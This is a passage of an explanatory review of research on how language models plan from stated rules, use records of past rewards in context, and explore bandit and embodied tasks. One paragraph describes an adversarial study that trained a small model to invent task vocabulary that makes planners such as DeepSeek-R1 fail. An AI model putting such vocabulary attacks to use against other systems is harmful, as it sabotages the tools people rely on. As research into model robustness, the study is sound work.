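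| Sokoban: push boxes to their goals | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |

The models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as Childsnack and Spanner. The planners kept a clear lead in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain in hindsight would have given 253 solved tasks, more than any model achieved. The planners run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory.

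### Why random names make planning harder

Renaming leaves the tasks themselves unchanged, so a drop in the score must come from how the model handles the names or from chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Random names are unlikely to help, so the counts probably vary by a few tasks from run to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 tasks is therefore only a rough estimate, but GPT-5's loss of 53 and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are too large to be explained by this variation.

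A high score with random names might also overstate a model's ability to reason from rules alone, because the model may recognise the original task. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did so in its written reasoning. For example, it identified a task with a grid and rules for pushing things as Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Recognition lets a model use strategies from its training. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works and needs almost no search.

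The model's total fell from 141 to 134 in the four domains it didn't recognise, and from 104 to 97 in the domains it did. If recognition explained the high score, the model should have lost much more in the unrecognised domains. This is good evidence that it can plan from unfamiliar rules, although it could have recognised a domain without writing that it had.

Random names also made Gemini 3.1 Pro write substantially more reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. The number of solved tasks doesn't reflect this extra reasoning, and a tighter limit would probably have widened the gap.

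*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) separates the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of its vocabulary more directly. It measures structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan and shows that an old planning heuristic can estimate this length without solving the task. The heuristic assumes that actions never make a fact false, counts the rounds of actions needed to reach each missing goal fact, and adds up the counts. In the three-block example, B can be on C after two rounds and A on B after three, so the estimate is 5, while the true length is 6. On three test domains, the rank correlation between the estimate and the true length averaged 0.93. The calculation doesn't use names, so the estimate is also 5 for the version with random strings.

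They then gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones:

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. It wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Because the shortest plans were identical at every level, Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the vocabulary.

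The design is sound, but 40 tasks is a small sample. The number solved fell from 27 to 16, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap slightly. Qwen 2.5-72B is also an older model. In another test by the same researchers, with separately generated tasks, it did slightly better on Mystery Blocksworld (35%) than on ordinary Blocksworld (30%), and they have no explanation for this. The 40-task experiment makes it plausible that names matter on their own, but it gives little evidence of how much they matter for current models.

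Names optimised to make a model fail can do even more damage. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names, rewarding it when another model's plan failed. A solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. Working zero-shot, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the trained model's names. In a simpler task, fetching a key and unlocking a door, its success rate fell from 83% to 14%.

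Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the misleading names into ordinary ones before planning. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies that had ruined its plans, and it planned well from the translated descriptions. So the model could work out the rules and could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. This may partly explain why the dictionary helped GPT-4 so little, since GPT-4 still had to translate and plan within one answer.

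### Following rules and looking ahead

Interpreting an action and tracking its effects involve only one step at a time, but searching for a plan requires some view of the whole problem. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models' abilities divide in roughly the same way. They used 1,040 questions of eight types. Some are about which actions are possible now or what an action changes. Others are about whether a situation can ever arise, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way, such as "A is clear" in the three-block task.

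The researchers compared several statistical models of the answers. The one they chose gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. With factors of 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is only 0.18.

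The first ability, which covers local rules and state changes, improved with model size and step-by-step reasoning, but the second, which covers what is reachable and what is unavoidable, barely improved. Some models were also given files in which to record visited states and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use the files, overall accuracy was no higher than with step-by-step reasoning alone. The largest models in the study have 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current models.

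Unsolvable tasks test the second ability most directly, because recognising them means ruling out every possible plan. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals. It identified only 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete but necessarily wrong plan for 54. Corrêa and colleagues count only valid plans, so their much better results for newer models don't show whether those models can recognise unsolvable tasks or find short plans. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

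### When the description is incomplete

In all these planning tests, the description states every rule and every fact about the starting state, and an action always has the same effect. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues say of such problems that "only deliberation is required". A model that solves them can work out the consequences of rules, but it may be poor at discovering rules it hasn't been given.

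Most descriptions of real tasks leave something out. The household simulator had rules that were missing from the prompt, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no explanation of what the actions do or what the goal is. The description of the five-button bandit includes everything except each button's chance of giving a reward, which the model can learn only by pressing the buttons.

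## Using a record of past rewards

After each press of a button, the harness adds the press and its reward to the context, and the model chooses again. The content and format of this record matter a great deal. The harness can keep every attempt or only the successful ones, and it can give the reward as a number or in words.

A model's performance may improve as the record grows even if the model ignores the rewards, because it can also learn from the attempts themselves. For example, a failed program still shows an overall approach and perhaps a nearly correct loop, which the model could reuse without considering the program's reward. To test whether rewards affect the model's next choice, an experimenter has to change the rewards and keep the attempts the same.

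### Gains from keeping a record

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned five text classification tasks into contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information before each choice and the best arm depends on it. In one task, Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's message, such as "It declined my transfer", and has to name what the customer wants. The prompt doesn't list the 77 possible answers, and the model is told only whether its own answer was right. The model went through 10,000 messages this way, and the researchers regularly measured its accuracy on 500 others.

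The obvious version of the loop, which kept every attempt, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.2% to 10.4%. When the harness kept only the correct answers, accuracy rose to about 65%. Accuracy was similar when the harness also varied the prompt by including each correct answer with a probability of only 10%. With this random selection, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2% to 72.2%. It reached 86.2% with human-labelled examples in the context instead.

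These are large gains, but in the successful versions the harness uses the reward to discard the failures, and the model sees only messages with correct answers. For the model, this is ordinary in-context learning from examples. One real difference, as Monea and colleagues point out, is that the model has to find the correct answers by guessing. Even so, we can learn little from the main results about whether a model can use a reward it reads.

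Their variations are better evidence on this. In some of them the harness kept wrong answers as well, with true, missing or inverted verdicts. These are the final accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B with random selection, on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 possible answers:

| Content of the record | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
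| All answers, true verdicts | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All answers, no verdicts | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All answers, inverted verdicts | 28.2% | 44.8% |

Accuracy was 15 and 19 percentage points higher with true verdicts than with none, so the model apparently made some use of them. But accuracy also rose by about 14 points on each task without any verdicts. On CLINC150, even inverted verdicts worked better than none, which is strange if the model treats "wrong" as evidence against an answer. Monea and colleagues call the gains without true rewards negligible, which fits the results of the version that showed the model every attempt, but not these.

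*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that language models carry out reinforcement learning within their context. Its harness shows the model all its earlier attempts at the same problem, each with a numerical reward. In one version, the prompt alternates between asking for a completely different attempt and asking for one that will earn a higher reward.

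One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 played the game and also, with a separate prompt, rated each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certainly reachable). In one attempt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model began with 10 − 4 = 6, which received a rating of 3. It then computed 13 − 6 = 7, which received a 0 because 7 and 9 cannot make 24. A player who understood these ratings would keep the first step and change the second, which leads to (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

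With a record of past rewards, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 such problems within 50 attempts. It solved 49% with 50 independent attempts and 47% with Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its own answers in words. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so they measure whether the model ever found a solution, not how good its last attempt was. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 points out of 100 with the reward record and 83 with Self-Refine. But on AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80.0% with the reward record and 83.3% with Self-Refine.

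A prompt that demands different answers will produce a wider range of them even if the model ignores the rewards. Song and colleagues checked this by asking only for different answers, without rewards, which worked significantly worse. Performance also dropped when they set every reward to zero. This suggests that the rewards helped, but a record full of zeros is not the same as a record without rewards, because it marks even the good attempts as worthless.

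### The same attempts with other rewards

Kwon and colleagues compared four kinds of record: one with the true reward for each attempt, one with the rewards flipped so that the best attempt looked like the worst, one with random rewards, and one with no rewards. The tasks came from ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes.

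They first let the record grow, using Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks from each set. The model did clearly better with a record than without one, but random and missing rewards worked about as well as true ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the gain remained even with flipped rewards. The test could still have missed a useful effect. On HumanEval+, true rewards raised the average score by 3.7 percentage points compared with no rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0.

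In this design, each attempt influences later ones, so after a few rounds the four records differ in more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed memory. For each programming task, they collected five independent attempts and varied only the rewards attached to them. They ran six models on 30 tasks from each of the two programming sets, for a total of 360 task-model pairs.

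A pair counted as sensitive to reward if the model scored higher with true rewards than with no record, random rewards or flipped rewards. If true rewards beat no record but did not beat both kinds of false reward, the improvement counted as independent of reward.

| Model | No improvement | Improvement regardless of reward | Sensitive to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
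| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

The better models gained more from the record, but they were hardly more sensitive to its rewards.

The models made little use of the rewards and mostly copied earlier attempts from the record. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts at a programming task, had it write 500 new programs, and counted how many had the same structure as a program in the record. Without seeing the record, the model wrote a matching program 16.3% of the time, because it tends to write similar code. Seeing the attempts without their rewards raised this to 34.3%.

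They also tracked the best and the worst attempt separately:

| What the model saw | Copies of the best attempt | Copies of the worst attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Attempts without rewards | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 13.2% | 3.2% |

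True rewards make the model copy the best attempt more often and the worst one less often, and flipping the rewards reverses both effects. But the model still copies the worst attempt far more often than it would have written the same program on its own. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record has a much larger effect than any change to its reward. Explicitly telling the model not to repeat earlier attempts hardly reduces copying, which stays at about 30% overall.

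Kwon and colleagues estimate that the effect of reward is about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt at all. They measured how much the log-probability of the worst attempt rises when it is in the record. The rise is 0.416 per token without rewards and 0.474 when a flipped reward presents the attempt as the best, a difference of 0.058. With the attempt's true, low reward, the rise is 0.360. The difference between the true and flipped rewards is therefore 0.114, or about 27% of 0.416, which is still smaller than the effect of showing the attempt but larger than the 14% estimate suggests.

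Breaking the programs in the record made surprisingly little difference. On MBPP+, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 0.245 with a record of its own attempts, 0.243 after the researchers shuffled the middle lines of those programs, and 0.242 after they inserted a token that caused a syntax error. With attempts at a different task, the score fell to 0.122. The model seems to need real attempts at the right problem, even if those attempts don't work.

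### Wrong labels and false rewards

This resembles an older finding about examples in prompts. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that giving the examples random labels often did little harm. For instance, a prompt might contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. Even with random labels, the examples show what kind of text to expect and what an answer looks like, and the model has already learned in training what a positive review is. Kwon and colleagues think that rewards in a record work like these labels, and that learning from such a record is therefore ordinary in-context learning rather than reinforcement learning.

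*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that larger models do follow changed labels. If the examples consistently call good reviews negative, a large model can adopt the reversed meaning, while smaller models tend to stick with what they learned in training. Larger models might also follow rewards better. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with at most 9 billion weights and mid-range commercial models, and they say that models above 100 billion remain untested.

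Other results fall in between. In *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answers questions similar to the one it has to solve, receives a verdict on each answer, and comments on its own reasoning. On one test it scored 70% to 71.5% with real verdicts and mostly below 69% with false ones, but even false verdicts led to higher scores than having no record. The wording of rewards may matter too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipped rewards led to noticeably worse results than true ones, which had not happened with numbers.

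### Rewards as the only clue

In all these tasks, a model can work out a good answer without seeing any rewards. The five-button bandit is different because only the rewards distinguish the buttons. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, used it to test exploitation separately from exploration. They gave the model a ready-made record of the reward for every button in every round, and asked it to choose the button with the highest average so far. One randomly chosen button had a higher probability of giving a reward than the other four, by a margin between 0 and 0.5.

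GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long records and when the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, chose the right button every time, so it can evidently compare average rewards across a long record. The older models' failures help explain why they did badly in full bandit runs, since an agent that can't identify the best button so far will struggle even if it explores well.

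The researchers then added contexts. Before each choice a screen shows some numbers, and a button's average reward depends on them through the formula

μ(z, a) = ⟨z, θ_a⟩ + γ_a.

Here z is the list of numbers on the screen, θ_a holds one hidden coefficient for each of them, γ_a is a hidden constant, and ⟨z, θ_a⟩ is the sum of each number times its coefficient. Say button A has coefficients 0.6 and −0.2 and constant 0.1, and button B has −0.4 and −0.5 and constant 0. If the screen shows 0.5 and −0.8, A is worth 0.56 on average and B only 0.20. If it shows −0.5 and −0.8, A is worth −0.04 and B 0.60. Because the better button depends on the screen, each button's overall average no longer shows which one to press. Each reward in the record also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, larger than the gap between A and B in either case, so no single row is reliable.

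Linear regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the hidden coefficients from the record and uses them to predict each button's reward. It is close to the best possible method here because the rewards follow a linear formula. With two buttons and two numbers, GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but GPT-4 outperformed even GPT-5.2 when GPT-4 could run Python code. With five buttons and five numbers, GPT-4o reached only about 60% with the most helpful summary of the record, well below the regression. Harris and Slivkins did not run GPT-5 models on these larger numerical puzzles because the models were too slow or expensive.

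Regression also did better than the language models in another puzzle, where it had no built-in advantage. The context was a description of items in a room, the actions were things like eating the food or leaving, and the rewards followed a non-linear rule. Regression found the best action about 70% of the time, and every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse. Although the puzzle used familiar words, the rewards were still noisy numbers that the models had to find a way to analyse.

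### One model, two results

Both studies tested GPT-5-mini. It used the rewards perfectly in the button puzzle, but only 2 of its 60 results in the programming tasks counted as sensitive to reward. Model size matters within the puzzle, where the older models failed, but it can't explain why the same model behaved so differently in the two studies.

The better explanation is how much information the reward adds to what the model already has. Swapping the rewards of two buttons in the puzzle changes which answer is correct, but changing the scores in a programming record doesn't change which program is correct. A capable model can tell from the code that an old program works and ignore a false score of zero. So if performance stays steady when the rewards are flipped, the model may be disregarding rewards it can tell are wrong, rather than unable to use rewards. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge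 that their experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

A single score also gives little information about how to improve a program. If a program passes 40% of its tests, the score shows that something is wrong but not where. In the Game of 24, a rating for each step shows where the attempt went wrong. This may be one reason Song and colleagues found more benefit from rewards.

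The count of 14 sensitive pairs also depends on the definition. Ties count against sensitivity, so if a model solves a task every time under all three kinds of reward, the pair is counted as improving regardless of reward. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would score highest by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or roughly 49. They did so in only 14, so many pairs probably tied. A tied pair can't show whether the model used the rewards, which makes 14 a poor estimate of how often rewards could help. The copying experiment doesn't have this problem, and it is the stronger evidence that the effect of reward is real but small in these tasks.

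Monea and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge almost directly by replacing the category names with meaningless ones such as "label5", so that the model could not guess a category from its name. Without rewards there was then no improvement, whereas Llama had improved without them when the categories had their original names. On CLINC150, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when the harness kept only correct answers, but finished at 0% when it kept every answer with its verdict. Rewards were therefore essential once prior knowledge was gone, but this small model could benefit from them only if the harness removed the wrong answers.

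The two results are therefore compatible. A good reasoning model can use rewards when they are the only clue and the prompt asks for the best option so far. The same model may make little use of rewards when past attempts and prior knowledge already point to an answer. Saying that language models in general learn by reinforcement within their context is too strong, as is saying that they only imitate. A more direct test would give one model the same kinds of record and vary only how much it can guess without the rewards.

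### Better than the neighbour

Even models that use rewards may not recall them accurately. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral for a bias that psychologists had found in people. People tend to judge an option by how it compared with the alternatives shown beside it, instead of by the reward it gave.

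In one of the five tasks, eight slot machines came in fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After each choice, the model saw what both machines in the pair had paid. Later it had to choose between machines from different pairs, without further feedback. For example, the $21 machine is a better choice than the $18 machine, even though the $21 machine had almost always paid less than its partner and the $18 machine had almost always paid more. An agent that always picks the higher average payout would choose the machine that had been the better one in its pair 62.5% of the time. The language models did so 72.1% of the time.

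Hayes and colleagues then added sentences to the prompt that compared the two payouts in each round, and the rate in this task rose to 92.6%. Across all five tasks and 1,200 runs, the comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on new combinations from 77.1% to 73.4%. Explicit comparisons help a model keep track of which machine won but make it more likely to lose the amounts.

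These models are now several generations old. In earlier work by the same group, asking a model to estimate the expected payouts before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Reasoning models can take that step without being asked, so the bias may well be weaker in them. GPT-5-mini's perfect score in the button puzzle doesn't establish this, because all five buttons appeared together. The slot machine task was easier than a normal bandit task in one respect, because the models saw the payout of the machine they had not chosen and so never had to give up a good option to learn about another.

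## Exploring options whose value is unknown

An agent can read its record correctly and still never try the best option, because the record contains nothing about options it hasn't tried. Suppose one button has a long history of paying 60% of the time, while an untried button is equally likely to have any chance of paying from 0% to 100%. The untried button's expected chance of paying is 50%, so an agent that always picks the button with the highest estimate will never try it.

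Now consider a simple plan: press the untried button once, keep it if it pays, and go back if it doesn't. The test costs 0.1 points on average. Half the time the button pays, which raises its estimated chance to 2/3, and each remaining press then gains 2/3 − 0.6, or 1/15 of a point. With N presses left, the plan changes the expected total by

−0.1 + ½ · (N − 1) · 1/15 = (N − 4)/30.

The plan is worth following if more than four presses remain, and it gains 3.2 points if 100 remain. An agent can't find this plan by comparing averages.

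### One success among many prompts

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for a prompt that would make GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 explore a Bernoulli bandit. They tested 32 designs, which combined five two-way choices. The prompt described the options as buttons or as advertisements to show to users, and it could include a hint to balance exploration and exploitation. It gave the history as a raw list of past rounds or as a summary of how often each option had been chosen and its average reward. The model either named one option or gave a probability for each, and it either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

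GPT-4 did best. These are its results in ten set-ups on the main five-button bandit, with ten runs of 100 rounds each:

| Change from the basic prompt | Suffix failures | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Summary | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Hint | 70% | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
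| Hint, summary, reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning, temperature 1 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning, probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning with a reminder | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The row for the summary alone shows most clearly that exploring is a separate ability from reading the record. Given the averages, GPT-4 read the record almost perfectly, picking the button with the highest average in 99% of rounds. Yet in six of ten runs, it never pressed the button that was actually best in the second half of the run.

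Both prompts that asked for probabilities avoided this, but GPT-4 kept spreading its presses over all the buttons and made little use of what it learned. Only the set-up in the last row avoided both faults. It differs from an unsuccessful one only in that the prompt ends with a reminder to reason. Without the reminder, GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning. No set-up succeeded with GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

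The basic prompt also failed in longer tests, where GPT-4 abandoned the best button in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran the successful set-up 40 times for 200 rounds, then replaced its summary with the raw record. Suffix failures rose from one run to five (3% to 12%). If the two versions had the same true failure rate, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. The version with the raw record also had the higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54 on the scale from a bad button to the best one. The evidence that the summary matters is therefore only suggestive, though it is consistent with GPT-4's trouble with long raw records in the exploitation tests.

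A summary of this kind also works only for simple problems. If there are thousands of options, or if the best option depends on the situation, an agent may see each combination of option and situation only once or twice, so an average for each combination summarises very little. Someone has to design a better summary, which can be as hard as solving the decision problem itself.

### Greediness, repetition and the knowing-doing gap

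*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines why models explore badly, using versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each model had 50 rounds on button tasks from EVOLvE, an earlier set of bandit tests.

The most common fault was greediness. With ten buttons and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. After the first ten rounds, the models rarely tried new buttons and instead kept choosing the one that had given the best rewards so far. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried fewer than half.

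Another fault was repeating frequent actions. Schmied and colleagues generated a record of random choices and then repeated its last action up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, whereas the 27B model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily instead. This repetition resembles the copying of past programs that Kwon and colleagues found, and both groups suspect that the cause is training models to imitate text.

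The third fault is the knowing-doing gap, in which the model works out the right action but takes a different one. The researchers asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute each button's score and press the button with the highest one. In 87% of its answers, the model's scores put the right button first. When its calculations were correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Under the paper's definitions, this error can occur only while some button is still untried, so the model typically worked out that it should try something new and then pressed a familiar button.

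The 27B model came close to UCB's regret when the harness made it try every button once at the start. This was the most effective remedy Schmied and colleagues tested, and it suggests that the model could choose reasonably well once the initial exploration was done for it. But 50 rounds are too few to tell whether it would have kept exploring after an unlucky start. With 20 buttons, the larger models even had lower regret than UCB, which the researchers attribute to the short test.

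Fine-tuning the 2B model on the rewards it earned only partly reduced these problems. After 30,000 updates, it tried about 50% of the ten buttons, 12 percentage points more than before. Adding a reward during training for each untried button it pressed raised this to 70%. Training on records of UCB's choices worked better still and brought the model's regret close to UCB's.

Adding randomness to a model's sampling can also help it explore. Gurjar and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that had mostly stuck to one button over 500 rounds, at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only reduced its regret from 90.0 to 86.9. At 1.5, the suffix failures disappeared and regret dropped to 34.6, but the model also produced more unusable answers.

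An alternative, DORA, has the model list several candidate actions. It gives each candidate a score s, which is high when the model assigns high and roughly equal probabilities to the action's words, and then picks action a with probability proportional to exp(λ·s_a). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked. At λ = 40, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 55 times as likely to be picked. In the bandit, λ rose from 0 to 40 over the run, so the harness controlled when to explore and when to stop. Regret fell to 28.7, compared with 17.6 for UCB, and DORA had no suffix failures.

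### Reasoning models against people

Newer reasoning models are much better at drawing conclusions from evidence, but they have improved less at choosing which evidence to gather. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two abilities with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green with equal probability. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the button that usually shows red. Only this final answer counts, so testing a button uses up a round but carries no other penalty. In each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable.

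The best strategy is to keep testing the available button that is currently most likely to be the unusual one. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being unusual. A single red result raises that chance to 37.5%, while a single green result lowers it to 6.25%.

The researchers measured two losses compared with perfect play. The sampling loss is what a player would still lose if a perfect reasoner gave the final answer from the player's own evidence. The inference loss is what the player loses by answering worse than that reasoner. Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed all 100 of their games, and the few others who took part, succeeded in about 61%, roughly level with GPT-5 mini, the best model. They got there differently:

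| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Across eight models tested at low and high reasoning effort, the extra reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case. Some models lost points by choosing unavailable buttons, which the human version of the game prevented. Excluding the games where this happened, reasoning still helped inference more than sampling.

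In this game, good sampling means pressing the leading candidate, and the models did that too rarely, so their failure differs from the greediness of the older models. They seem to have trouble choosing a useful test even when no reward favors a different choice. The game can't show whether people would also explore better than the models in a real bandit, where every test may mean fewer points.

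### Useful information that agents ignore

An agent may also run into an option that nobody told it about. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the places where agents work. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle things like email and calendars, it was a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers then counted how often agents came across the solution and how often they opened, ran or requested it:

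| | Came across it | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models from 2025: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on similar terminal tasks.

The researchers had another model read the agents' reasoning after each missed opportunity to check whether they had a good reason to leave the file alone, such as suspecting a trap or thinking that using it would be cheating. This model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these agents never mentioned the file.

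Written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acts as it does, so training may still have made the models reluctant to use ready-made answers. But other results point to a lack of attention. Calling the file README.md, a name that agents routinely open, made no difference. When the harness asked gpt-oss-120b to consider whether anything it had just seen might be relevant, the model used the solution in 53% of runs instead of 37%. When the prompt told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs.

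More reasoning helped too. When gpt-oss-120b came across the solution in a Terminal-Bench run, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool had the opposite effect, although it generally improved their results on the ordinary tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that these agents go straight to editing and explore less.

### Cabinets that robots never open

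Frontier models from autumn 2026 have a similar problem when they control a robot. For *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) built ten tasks in simulated kitchens, where the model sees camera images and directs a robot arm on a mobile base. In each task, the robot has to discover something it isn't told, such as which drawer contains an object, what is written under a mug or which parcel is the odd one out on a balance. The model can make up to 200 decisions and must press a submit button when it considers the task done.

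GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2% of its 500 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 11.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2.0%. In the two tasks most like an open search, finding objects around a kitchen and finding them in the dark with a lamp, the five models together succeeded once in 500 attempts.

Poor motor control explains only a small part of this. When the researchers supplied the missing information and tested single actions such as picking up an object or opening a container, the three best models succeeded 72% to 81% of the time. The researchers then traced each failure in the full tasks to the first mistake that the robot didn't correct:

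| First uncorrected mistake | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gathered the necessary evidence | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Had the evidence but decided wrongly | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Failed to carry out the action | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Disturbed something important | 13% | 7% | 12% |

In 27% to 29% of failures, the object was still inside a drawer, cabinet, box or cover that the robot never opened. The model had usually seen this hiding place in five or more observations. Hiding places that never came into view account for only 1% to 2% of failures. In another 9% to 11%, the model committed too early. For example, it often boxed a parcel as the odd one before its weighings could have shown which parcel was odd.

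A controlled comparison supports this diagnosis. When objects started out of view or under a cover, success fell by 8 to 10 points, and all the additional failures came from missing evidence.

Some cabinets may have stayed unopened because the models ran short of decisions, though. Opus 5.5 typically had 24 decisions left when it gave up, and it needed 26 on average to open a compartment, so it could rarely have searched another cabinet. Its mistake was using too many decisions earlier. GPT-6 Astra needed only ten decisions to open a compartment, but it usually submitted unfinished work, and only 27% of its submissions were correct.

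GPT-6 Astra can learn by trial and error in at least one setting. In the Puzzle Box task, sliding bolts block one another and must be removed in the right order. When a cover hid how the bolts depended on one another, GPT-6 Astra used more moves but still succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 94% without the cover. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%, and in 12 of its 26 failures it pulled the same blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. Testing a few bolts that either move or don't is much easier than searching a whole kitchen, and the result of each pull doesn't depend on chance.

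### What remains open about plain bandits

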